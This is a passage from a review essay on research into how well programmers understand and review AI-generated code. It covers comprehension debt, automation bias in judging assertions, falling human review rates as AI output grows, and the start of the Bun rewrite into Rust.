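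The agent users finished faster and built more accurate games, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. They were worse at recalling which functions it contained, telling it from an equivalent version, and saying what a snippet was for. The first two are largely tests of memory. The gap did not extend to questions about how the game would behave if someone changed a given snippet, which test something closer to what a programmer needs when fixing a bug.

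The students then all had to extend their games with the limited chatbot. The agent users started with better code but did not do much better. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

These results fit Spinellis's idea of a missing gate. Students who knew more about web programming built more accurate games with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference among the agent users, because nearly all of their games were accurate. In both groups, students with more knowledge understood their code better. A teacher or manager could not have told from the agent users' finished games who understood the code.

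Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared how well people find mistakes in generated, self-written and unfamiliar code. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat model, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted small mistakes, such as a plus changed to a minus, in both methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

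| | Written alone | Written with the chat model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

After adjusting for experience and other differences, Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 32.5 seconds per mistake in self-written code, 41.6 in generated code and 87.2 in unfamiliar code. The difference between self-written and generated code was only just significant (p = 0.043), while unfamiliar code clearly took longer. Memory explains part of the advantage of self-written code. Participants said they recognised 59% of the mistakes they found in it because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code.

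People had some sense of what they did not know, since those who rated their understanding higher also found mistakes faster. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Spinellis. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood the two methods equally well, and ten admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

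*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 mostly novice programmers, reports that those who used ChatGPT performed better but retained less and felt less ownership of their code.

### Beginners

The lowest scores come from people who have barely learned to program. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 32 students who had taken one introductory Python course. Each student did five tasks, 160 in all. In each task, they read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read a version generated by Code Llama, an older model from Meta, and predicted what that code would actually return.

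One task asked for a function that reverses the letters in each word of a list and then sorts the list. Here is a shortened equivalent of one of the faulty versions:

```python
def reverse_and_sort(items):
    flipped = sorted(w[::-1] for w in items)
    return [w[::-1] for w in flipped]
```

Given "tab" and "cat", the function should return "bat" and "tac". This version reverses the letters a second time, so it returns the original words. To see this, a student has to both know that `[::-1]` reverses a word and follow the code instead of the description.

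The students predicted all three outputs correctly from the description in 95 of the 160 tasks, but from the code in only 52 (32.5%). This measure is strict, because a student who gets each output right 69% of the time, independently of the others, will get all three right only about a third of the time.

Eighteen of the 32 students said the code used Python features they did not know. Zi and colleagues had warned the students that the code might contain bugs. Even so, 29 of them at least once predicted the same output from the code as from its description, when the code actually returned something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias.

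These results are weak evidence about professionals. An experienced Python programmer reads `[::-1]` without effort, and at work could run the function to see what it does. Zi and colleagues also deliberately made half of the code faulty, which lowered the scores, since students did much better on correct code. The experiment didn't include human-written code for comparison, so it can't show that generated code is harder for beginners than code written by people. Experienced programmers may well still see what a function is supposed to do instead of what it does, but this study didn't measure how often.

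### Comprehension debt

In 1992, Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because a team saves time now but has to do extra work later. Comprehension debt applies the same idea to knowledge, and refers to the gap between the code a team runs and the code its members understand.

Suppose a team doesn't read the function that fetches customers' balances before merging it. The team saves an hour, and nothing seems wrong until a customer with money in the bank asks why their balance is zero. Someone then has to trace the zero to a failed lookup under pressure, which is more work than reading the code would have been.

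Researchers use several related terms with overlapping meanings. Oertel and colleagues cite Ahmad for "comprehension debt", though Ahmad may not have coined it. Ahmad studied 621 student diaries and identified ways the debt builds up, such as accepting code as a black box. Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of a system, which is close to what Naur meant by the loss of a theory.

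Other researchers use "cognitive debt" to describe effects on a person's mental effort and possibly their skills. Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term in a study of 54 people writing essays, in which ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their work. A programmer who has lost no skill can still have comprehension debt if an agent wrote the payment system and they have not looked at the code.

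Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding they need for current or future work. A script that renames some files once and is then deleted creates almost no debt, even if nobody understands it, but the same lack of understanding of a payment system could be expensive.

Nobody has measured how much extra work programmers in a working company face later because they accepted code they didn't understand. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, using the chat model cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Searching the generated code for mistakes then took 30 seconds longer than searching self-written code, and people missed a few more of them. For a single method that its author returned to within the same session, the ten minutes saved outweighed these drawbacks. The experiment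 didn't test what happens months later in a large system, when the author has forgotten the prompt and many unread pieces of code depend on each other.

### Libraries and colleagues' code

Some programmers will find this unremarkable, since to them generated code is just more code that someone else wrote. They have always relied on libraries they never read, and colleagues write most of the code in any large project.

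The comparison with colleagues' code has some support. Oertel's participants understood code they had generated better than code they had never seen, probably because they had written the prompt, looked at the result and fitted it into the project. A programmer who works this way may know generated code at least as well as a colleague's. The experiment tests this only roughly, because the unfamiliar solutions came from a library or another language model, not from colleagues, and contained five planted mistakes instead of four.

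But when a colleague writes the code, the rest of the team can consult that colleague, as Naur's group B could take its patches to group A. By Oertel's figures, a team normally has one person who finds 88.5% of the mistakes and others who find 66.9%. If a model writes the code, the best-informed person finds 80%. If an agent writes it and nobody reads it, everyone may find only 66.9%.

The comparison with libraries is harder to assess, because none of these experiments tested it. A programmer who calls `requests` does not need to know how it works inside. Its maintainers know, its documentation describes how it behaves, and many other people use the same code and may report its faults. A function generated for one project has no maintainers except the team that merged it, and usually no documentation beyond its own comments. The comparison justifies not understanding code only when someone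 else understands it, or when its behaviour is so well documented and tested that users rarely need to.

It is also unclear how much detail a theory of a program must contain. Group A's advantage came from knowing the compiler's design, and Naur never required anyone to remember every line. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines the published advice of four experienced users of coding agents. Hashimoto writes about building and maintaining his own understanding of the code. Steinberger says he does not read the code but does know the system's architecture and overall design.

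Steinberger may therefore have much of the understanding Naur thought essential. The risk comes from decisions the agent made without his knowledge, such as recording a failed lookup as a zero.

The experiments can't show whether knowing the design is enough, because they tested individuals on small pieces of work, usually within a few hours. Naur and Storey were concerned with what a whole team knows. To measure that, researchers would have to ask everyone on a project the same questions about its code, and ask them again as agents write more of the code and the people who directed the agents leave.

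## Can reviewers find the faults?

In the few experiments that measured it, people found about half to four fifths of the mistakes in generated code. The code in those experiments was short, the models were mostly old, and the participants knew they were supposed to judge whether the code was correct. None of the experiments measured how often professional reviewers catch real faults in changes written by current coding agents.

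### What reviewers miss in any code

Reviewers also miss faults in code that people wrote, so a detection rate for generated code means little without a comparison. As a rough comparison, participants in Oertel's experiment found 66.9% of the planted mistakes in short Java methods they had never seen. Reviewers at work would probably find a smaller share because, unlike the participants, they don't know whether there are mistakes to find.

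Much of everyday review isn't about faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open-source projects by Beller and colleagues, in which about 15% of the changes resulting from review concerned logic or larger defects. Most of the changes improved things like structure and documentation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird, who found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. A reviewer who can't work out what a change does can still comment on its names and layout.

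Professional engineers sometimes review faulty code without leaving a comment. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four short pieces of code each. Three of the pieces contained two to four planted bugs. Some engineers left no comment even on those, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one comment. They did not count how many bugs the engineers found. Some engineers may have noticed bugs without bothering to report them, since the only reward for the half-hour session was a place in a draw for four $50 gift cards.

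### Reading code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues tested whether people read code differently when they believe a language model wrote it. They showed 32 practitioners, with an average of seven years in the industry, four Python files of about 77 lines each, presented as pull requests. People had written all of the code before October 2021, but in two of the four files, each participant saw one or two passages under a label that named a fictional AI tool and quoted the prompt. Other participants saw the same passages without the label, so a difference in how the two groups read them can be attributed to the label.

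An eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Total fixation time measures how long someone spent looking at a passage. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

People spent longer on labelled code, but mainly when it was complicated. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. It made almost no difference on simple code, such as a function for converting Celsius to Kelvin that closely resembled the functions around it. Saccades (the eye's quick jumps between points) were about the same length with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, although several said in interviews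 that they had.

Saccade length is only a proxy for thoroughness, and the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. The researchers planted faults in all four files, but they didn't score who found which ones, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. They cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. Looking longer may help people find bugs, or people may look longer once they have noticed something wrong.

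Reviewers' criteria may matter more than a few extra seconds. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same standards to all the code. One explained, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." The other twelve changed their criteria depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI more could spend longer than usual on the function that fetches customers' balances and still approve it, because the names and layout are fine.

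Fourteen participants also used the prompt in the label. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check that the code met it, while others read it first as an explanation of the code. According to Khojah and colleagues, Tang and colleagues saw similar movements in an eye-tracking study of people validating and repairing code from GitHub Copilot. Developers who knew that a model had written the code searched more and looked back and forth more often between code and comments. Bertram and colleagues had earlier found that people who believed a patch was machine-made shifted their attention from the code to its tests.

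That shift is a good idea only if the tests are good. In Mitsui's experiment, more than 40% of the generated test sets could not distinguish two programs based on different interpretations of the requirement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a study in which developers found agents' code hard to review when it was unfamiliar, and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

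### Does a label change the verdict?

The Microsoft experiment tested how labels affect engineers' opinions. Butler and colleagues randomly assigned each piece of code a sentence saying whether the author had used AI, and a job title for the author, either "Level 1" (junior) or "Principal". The sentence about AI had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code's quality, readability or security, how competent they thought the author was, or how many comments they left. But they rated the same code lower on quality, readability and security when the author had the junior title.

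Other studies have found a bias against AI. Butler and colleagues describe one by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code, which may be why the penalty disappeared. Some participants may also have overlooked the label describing whether the author had used AI. Of the reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the code was labelled as written with AI, compared with 7 of 236 when it was labelled as written without it.

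*Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment from before language models were common, in which participants admitted to a bias against computer-generated code. They justified the bias by saying that such code was too complex and harder to understand, although people had written all the code in the experiment.

Labels can also affect how people read without affecting what they decide. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six Java patches with different labels for priority and for the author's experience. The students spent more time and visual effort on patches marked as high priority and rated them better, but were no more or less likely to accept them.

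### Automation bias

Psychologists have found in many fields that people check an automated system's output too little, which is called automation bias. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises some of the findings. People rely on an AI more when its answer is hard to check. An explanation can make them rely on it more whether or not the answer is right. Making people work on the problem before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but requires more effort from them.

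The first two of these conditions hold in code review. Reviewers have to understand a change to check it properly, and *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers tend to avoid that work when their priority is to finish the task. Coding agents also usually provide a fluent summary of what they did and why.

The experiments with labels show no sign of automation bias. People reviewed code just as carefully, or slightly more carefully, when they believed that AI had written it. But earlier eye-tracking studies found that programmers looked less at Copilot's code than at a human partner's, and never looked at about half of the suggestions. The situations were different, because Khojah's participants only had to review someone else's file, while a programmer with a suggestion on the screen is trying to finish a program, and checking each suggestion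 delays that.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. A programmer who accepts a renamed variable at a glance has probably checked it enough. To show bias, an experiment has to compare how much people check with how often the output is wrong. It needs both the detection rate, which is the share of faulty code that reviewers catch, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct code that they wrongly call faulty. The detection rate is not enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a rate of 100% without distinguishing faulty code from correct code.

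### Half of the wrong assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, to judge ten assertions each. An assertion is a line that states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. The assertions in this experiment described what a function must return. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them for 26 small Python functions, and the researchers chose one correct and one wrong assertion for each function. The participants could assume that the functions themselves were correct.

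One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. This is its wrong assertion, with clearer names:

```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in first
                         if v in second and result.count(v) == 1])
```

The assertion recomputes the answer from the first list and compares it with what the function returned. If the first list is `[1, 1, 2]` and the second is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion computes `[1, 1]` and stops the program. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong. Trying the two examples in the function's description would not have revealed the error, because neither has a repeat in the first list, so the assertion passes on both.

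Over all the functions, the verdicts came out like this:

| | Judged correct | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct assertions | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Wrong assertions | 51.0% | 49.0% |

The detection rate was therefore 49.0% and the false alarm rate 26.1%. Someone who guessed would have had about the same figure for both, so the participants could tell right from wrong to some extent, but not well. Suppose a team starts with 50 correct and 50 wrong assertions and keeps those that a reader like this accepts. The share of wrong ones among them would be

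$$\frac{50 \times 0.510}{50 \times 0.510 + 50 \times 0.739} = \frac{25.5}{62.45} \approx 41\%$$

All that reading would have reduced the share of wrong assertions from 50% to 41%.

The participants did not realize how badly they were doing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Programming experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions and use of language models did not predict who did better.

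### Trust or difficulty?

Kaufman and Murali offer two explanations for the gap between correct and wrong assertions. People may be inclined to accept what an AI produces, or it may be harder to find a mistake than to confirm that something is right. The experiment used only model-written assertions, so it had no human-written ones for comparison and could not separate the two explanations.

The results for individual functions suggest that difficulty was a major factor. Three of the four functions below had the largest gaps between the two assertions, and `any_int` had one of the smallest.

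| Function | Recognised the correct assertion | Recognised the wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92.3% | 10.0% |
| `has_close_elements` | 76.9% | 17.6% |
| `any_int` | 82.4% | 75.0% |
| `match_parens` | 18.2% | 82.4% |

For `match_parens`, most people rejected both assertions, including the correct one. That result can't come from a general readiness to believe the AI. But only about 14 people on average judged each assertion, so the individual percentages are rough.

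The researchers then watched ten more programmers, seven of them professionals, think aloud as they judged five assertions each. The programmers often compared an assertion with the function's description part by part. This worked well for `any_int`, where the description required all the numbers to be integers and the wrong assertion did not check this. It works less well for `common`, where a reader can see the fault only by thinking of a list with a repeated element and tracing it through the assertion.

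People rarely looked for an input that would break an assertion unless they already had doubts. They judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they used such an input. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected a problem and were confirming it. Of the 50 judgments people made, 11 were mistaken. Twelve of the 50 relied at least partly on intuition, and seven of those were mistaken.

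This makes plausible-looking faults harder to find, since nothing about them prompts the reader to try to break the code. The times from the main experiment fit this explanation. People took an average of 123 seconds to recognise a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

Comparing code with a description also can't reveal a missing step that the description doesn't mention. The comparison would show that the balance function stores nothing, but not that its calls to the bank have no time limit.

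Assertions are compact and harder to work out than most lines of code, so the 49% detection rate may not apply to ordinary functions. Oertel's participants found 80% of the planted mistakes, but they had written the methods with a chat model and knew that the mistakes were there. The detection rate for the students in the study by Wen and colleagues was between these two. The three experiments differ too much in their tasks and readers for their rates to be compared directly.

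### Comments make code easier to accept

Programmers use more of the generated code when it has comments. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers ten minutes to try to solve a JavaScript puzzle by themselves. Each then received a solution from ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked in a second attempt. The researchers measured how similar the final program was to ChatGPT's, ignoring the comments.

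People's programs were closer to ChatGPT's solution when that solution included comments (p = 0.027). Neither expertise nor attitude to AI made a significant difference to how much of the solution people adopted, and expertise did not significantly change the effect of the comments. Only seven people left their own program unchanged.

All of ChatGPT's solutions were correct, so it was sensible to adopt them, and the experiment can't show whether comments also lead people to adopt faulty code. If comments help people understand code, they should make people more willing to use good code and less willing to use bad code.

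Kaufman and Murali had expected something like that. They showed people assertions with no comment, an accurate comment, or a comment that was wrong in one of several ways. Accurate comments did not make people significantly better at judging the assertions. People did worst with comments that were true but left out part of what the assertion required. Their accuracy with these was 54.3%, significantly lower than with accurate comments and also below the 62.7% with no comment. Yet they were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

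Incomplete comments are common because a short comment has to leave something out. Above the balance function, a model might write "Fetch each customer's balance from the bank". This is true, but a reader who believes it has less reason to study the `except` clause. Sonar found that Opus 5 comments its code more heavily than Opus 4.8 did. If these two experiments are a guide, the extra comments could make the code more persuasive without making its faults easier to find.

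### Security and confidence

Security flaws are even harder to find, because insecure code usually does what the programmer wanted. In the best-known early study, by Perry and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026). The models of that time are long out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how secure generated code is today, but its finding that developers' confidence did not match the security of their code has held up better.

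In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did programming tasks that involved security libraries, some with GitHub Copilot and some without. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the more complex tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The developers knew the researchers would evaluate security, yet only a few thought about it explicitly while using Copilot, and many did not realise their finished code was insecure.

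These developers were writing code rather than reviewing it, but they had accepted the result as finished, the same judgment a reviewer makes. Nobody managed it without Copilot either, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Professionals also overlook security problems in code they write themselves.

AI may change when programmers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* also reports on 15 professional engineers, whom researchers interviewed and watched working with AI assistants. Security questions that programmers used to deal with while writing code now seemed to come up only when they reviewed it. For example, a programmer who writes a database query by hand has to decide how to insert the customer's name, and may then remember that a malicious name could change the query. When AI writes the query, it has already been decided how to insert the name, and the programmer has to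 notice that choice while reading the code.

*SWE-chat* (2026) examines records of real people working with coding agents. In vibe coding, a person leaves the writing to the agent. According to an automatic scanner, vibe-coded commits introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that a person and an agent worked on together. People may use vibe coding for different kinds of projects, such as prototypes, so the lack of human attention may not explain the whole difference. The agents' messages rarely expressed uncertainty, and users usually found mistakes only by inspecting the output.

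*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 people, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Their most common concern about coding agents was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 people named, while 12 named losing their own understanding of the code.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments that scored detection combined professional reviewers, a current model and realistic changes. Kaufman and Murali had mostly professionals, but the assertions came from models that are now old. Wen's readers were students, and Zi's were beginners predicting what code would return. The two studies with the most realistic review tasks, by Khojah and by Butler, didn't score detection. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper about pull requests written with AI, still lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers as future work.

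A useful experiment would have to separate faults that tests reveal from faults that they miss, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) does. In the study, people have an agent write small Python functions. Some functions are correct, some contain a "blatant" defect that makes the supplied checks fail, and some contain a "silent" defect that the checks miss. Finding a blatant defect takes little more than reading the test results, but people can find a silent one only by reviewing the code.

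The severity of the faults also matters. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found more faults in total when they had a language model's review to help them, but the number of serious faults they found stayed the same.

Realistic faults are hard to obtain. Researchers who plant a fault know where it is, but a plus sign changed to a minus may be easier to spot than generated code that does something other than what the programmer wanted. Faults from real projects avoid this problem, but developers find some of them only months after the merge and never find others, so nobody can be certain which changes without a known fault are correct.

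The better the model, the larger the experiment has to be. If 5% of an agent's changes are faulty, the researchers need about 1,000 reviews to observe 50 decisions about faulty code. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of the 50, or 30%. The margin of error would be about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{50}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points in either direction. It is much cheaper to make half of the code faulty, as Kaufman and Murali did with the assertions and Zi and colleagues did with functions. But people who keep coming across faults have good reason to look for more, while a reviewer whose agent is right 95 times out of 100 may stop expecting them.

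### Fewer faults and weaker review

Reviewers can detect a smaller share of faulty changes and still let fewer through. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes from an older model, 20 of which are faulty. Its reviewers detect 60% of the faulty changes, so 8 get through. The team then moves to a better model, which gets only 5 changes in 100 wrong. The remaining faults are subtler and the reviewers have become less alert, so they detect only 30%, but an average of just 3.5 faulty changes per 100 get through.

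| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes out of 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Faulty changes detected | 12 | 1.5 |
| Faulty changes accepted | 8 | 3.5 |
| Good changes rejected | 8 | 9.5 |
| Good changes accepted | 72 | 85.5 |
| Share of accepted changes that are faulty | 8 of 80 (10%) | 3.5 of 89 (3.9%) |

In general, if a share $p$ of the changes is faulty, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the share of accepted changes that are faulty is

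$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The reviewers are half as good at finding faults as before, but the team still ends up with fewer than half as many. Even if the reviewers detected nothing, 5 of the 90.5 accepted changes would be faulty, or 5.5%, well below the original 10%. It takes both the detection rate and the number of faults that reach customers to see that the results improved while the reviewers became less useful.

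Reviewers would notice that their objections are right less often when the model improves. With the older model, 12 of the 20 changes they reject are faulty, so 60% of their objections are right. With the better model, they reject 11 changes and only 1.5 are faulty, about 14%. When six out of seven objections are unfounded, colleagues may start to ignore them all, including the one that is right.

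It could even be reasonable for reviewers to read less. Suppose that a faulty change takes ten hours to repair once it is in use, and ignore the time spent on false alarms. With the older model, reviewing 100 changes prevents 12 such repairs and saves 120 hours, or 72 minutes per change. With the better model, it saves 15 hours, or 9 minutes per change. If the only purpose of review is to find faults, a half-hour review saves more time than it takes with the older model but not with the better one. Apparent automation bias might then be a sensible use of time, although a reviewer would need to know the real fault rate to be sure, and few do.

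The averages also count all faults equally. The better model may no longer make mistakes that are easy to see and fix, but still make wrong assumptions about payments or access rights. If each faulty change the team accepts now does on average more than 8 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2.3 times as much harm as before, the team is worse off despite accepting fewer of them. It will also accept more faulty changes than before if it reviews more than 2.3 times as many changes.

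## What happens when there is more code than people can read?

Several large AI developers report that AI now writes most of their new code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the company's share at 75% in April 2026. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists OpenAI among the companies that report 75% or more. All three companies sell models that write code, and "new code" is not quite the same as "merged code".

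Anthropic later reported that Claude "led" 26% of its overall research and development work in August 2026, meaning Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve the work without understanding the code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

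Outside these companies, more than 70% of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey said they used AI daily, and Google's 2025 DORA report put adoption at 90%. None of these figures measures how much code goes unread, because an engineer could still read everything a model writes if there isn't too much of it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company as its output grew. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on their use of coding tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

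The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

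The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough count for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

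| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the increase in reviewers. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The company relied on AI reviewers to make up the difference, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

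A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. The reviewers who looked at AI-labelled changes also gave them some scrutiny. These changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The practitioners in Khojah's study also spent longer on code with an AI label, though mainly when it was complicated.

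Pull requests that received human comments also took longer to finish. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped human review, not because reviewers got faster.

### What a flat revert rate can show

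A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because it broke something. At this company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after the surge than before it. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the unreviewed changes had often broken the product within days, engineers would have had to undo a lot of them.

But the number of failures can grow even when the revert rate stays flat. Suppose 2% of pull requests are reverts. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, 2 were reverts. When it produces 310 in the same time, about 6 are. If each revert follows a failure, users experience about three times as many failures.

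The measure also records who made each revert rather than who wrote the reverted code. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts, but this does not show whether engineers reverted AI-written code less often.

Some faults never lead to a revert. The function that records a failed lookup as a zero balance could run for months before a customer complained. By then other code might depend on it, so an engineer would probably correct it with a new change. Bug fixes grew faster than other work at this company. At April 2026 usage levels, the estimated number of fixes per developer was 2.6 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They identified fixes partly from titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do, so some of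 the increase may come from the wording.

The researchers checked how often an author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not especially with repairs. This test would miss a fault that was found two months later or one that a colleague fixed.

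The share of pull requests that the company merged is even less informative. He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat, but they also report that it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Merging also depends on reviewers, so a steady merge rate can mean either that the code is as good as before or that reviewers have become more lenient.

### Reviewers in other projects

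The same pressure appears in public projects, although studies differ on how many changes go unreviewed. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. They found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detected trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detected traces, but that gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor. However, people reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that merged at least 300 in a quarter, usually with automation. In early 2024, they had reviewed about half.

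Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per 1,000 changed lines. By mid-2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% on the others. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or each change may have contained more lines that needed no comment. Some recent models write far more lines than their predecessors for the same task. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI in only 17% of pull requests even at the end of the period, so the other group must include a good deal of generated code, which makes the comparison between the two less clear.

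*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports much worse results for open-source projects. Of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI, 79.0% received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. One likely reason for the difference is that Bodkin and colleagues chose prominent AI developers and large organisations, whereas a small project may have nobody else to review the code. Among contributors who used AI, those with little ownership of the code also had their work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A shortage of reviewers can't easily explain that, and one would expect projects to be more cautious about a change from someone who barely knows the project.

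*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyses 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts that show what reviewers object to. The researchers found the posts by searching for "ai slop", a term for low-quality generated content, so the sample leans towards complaints and cannot show how common the problems are.

One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each on top of their own work. Another poster described colleagues' pull requests of one or two thousand lines that were recognisably AI-written after five minutes. A third felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". One reviewer asked the developers who submitted a change whether they knew what their code did, learned that they did not, and refused to approve it.

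Baltes and colleagues compare the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from using a shared resource but everyone suffers when it is exhausted. An author who submits generated code without reading it saves an hour but adds an hour to the reviewer's work. The time saved shows up in the number of pull requests, while the extra reviewing is easy to overlook. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the target included merged pull requests but no measure of review. In open source, the reviewers are often volunteers who can stop reviewing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their rewards for reporting security flaws after AI-written reports took up their time without identifying real flaws.

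### Half a million lines in eleven days

Sometimes there is so much code that more reviewers would hardly help. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its 535,496 lines were written in Zig, a language in which programmers largely manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. In May 2026, its creator had Claude translate the program into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and that he merged the result after 11 days. He has an interest in the story, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used one of the company's models before its release.

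Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. This is an assumption to make the arithmetic concrete, and real speeds vary with the code and the reader. Reading as many lines as the original program contained would take

$$\frac{535{,}496}{400} \approx 1{,}340 \text{ hours}$$

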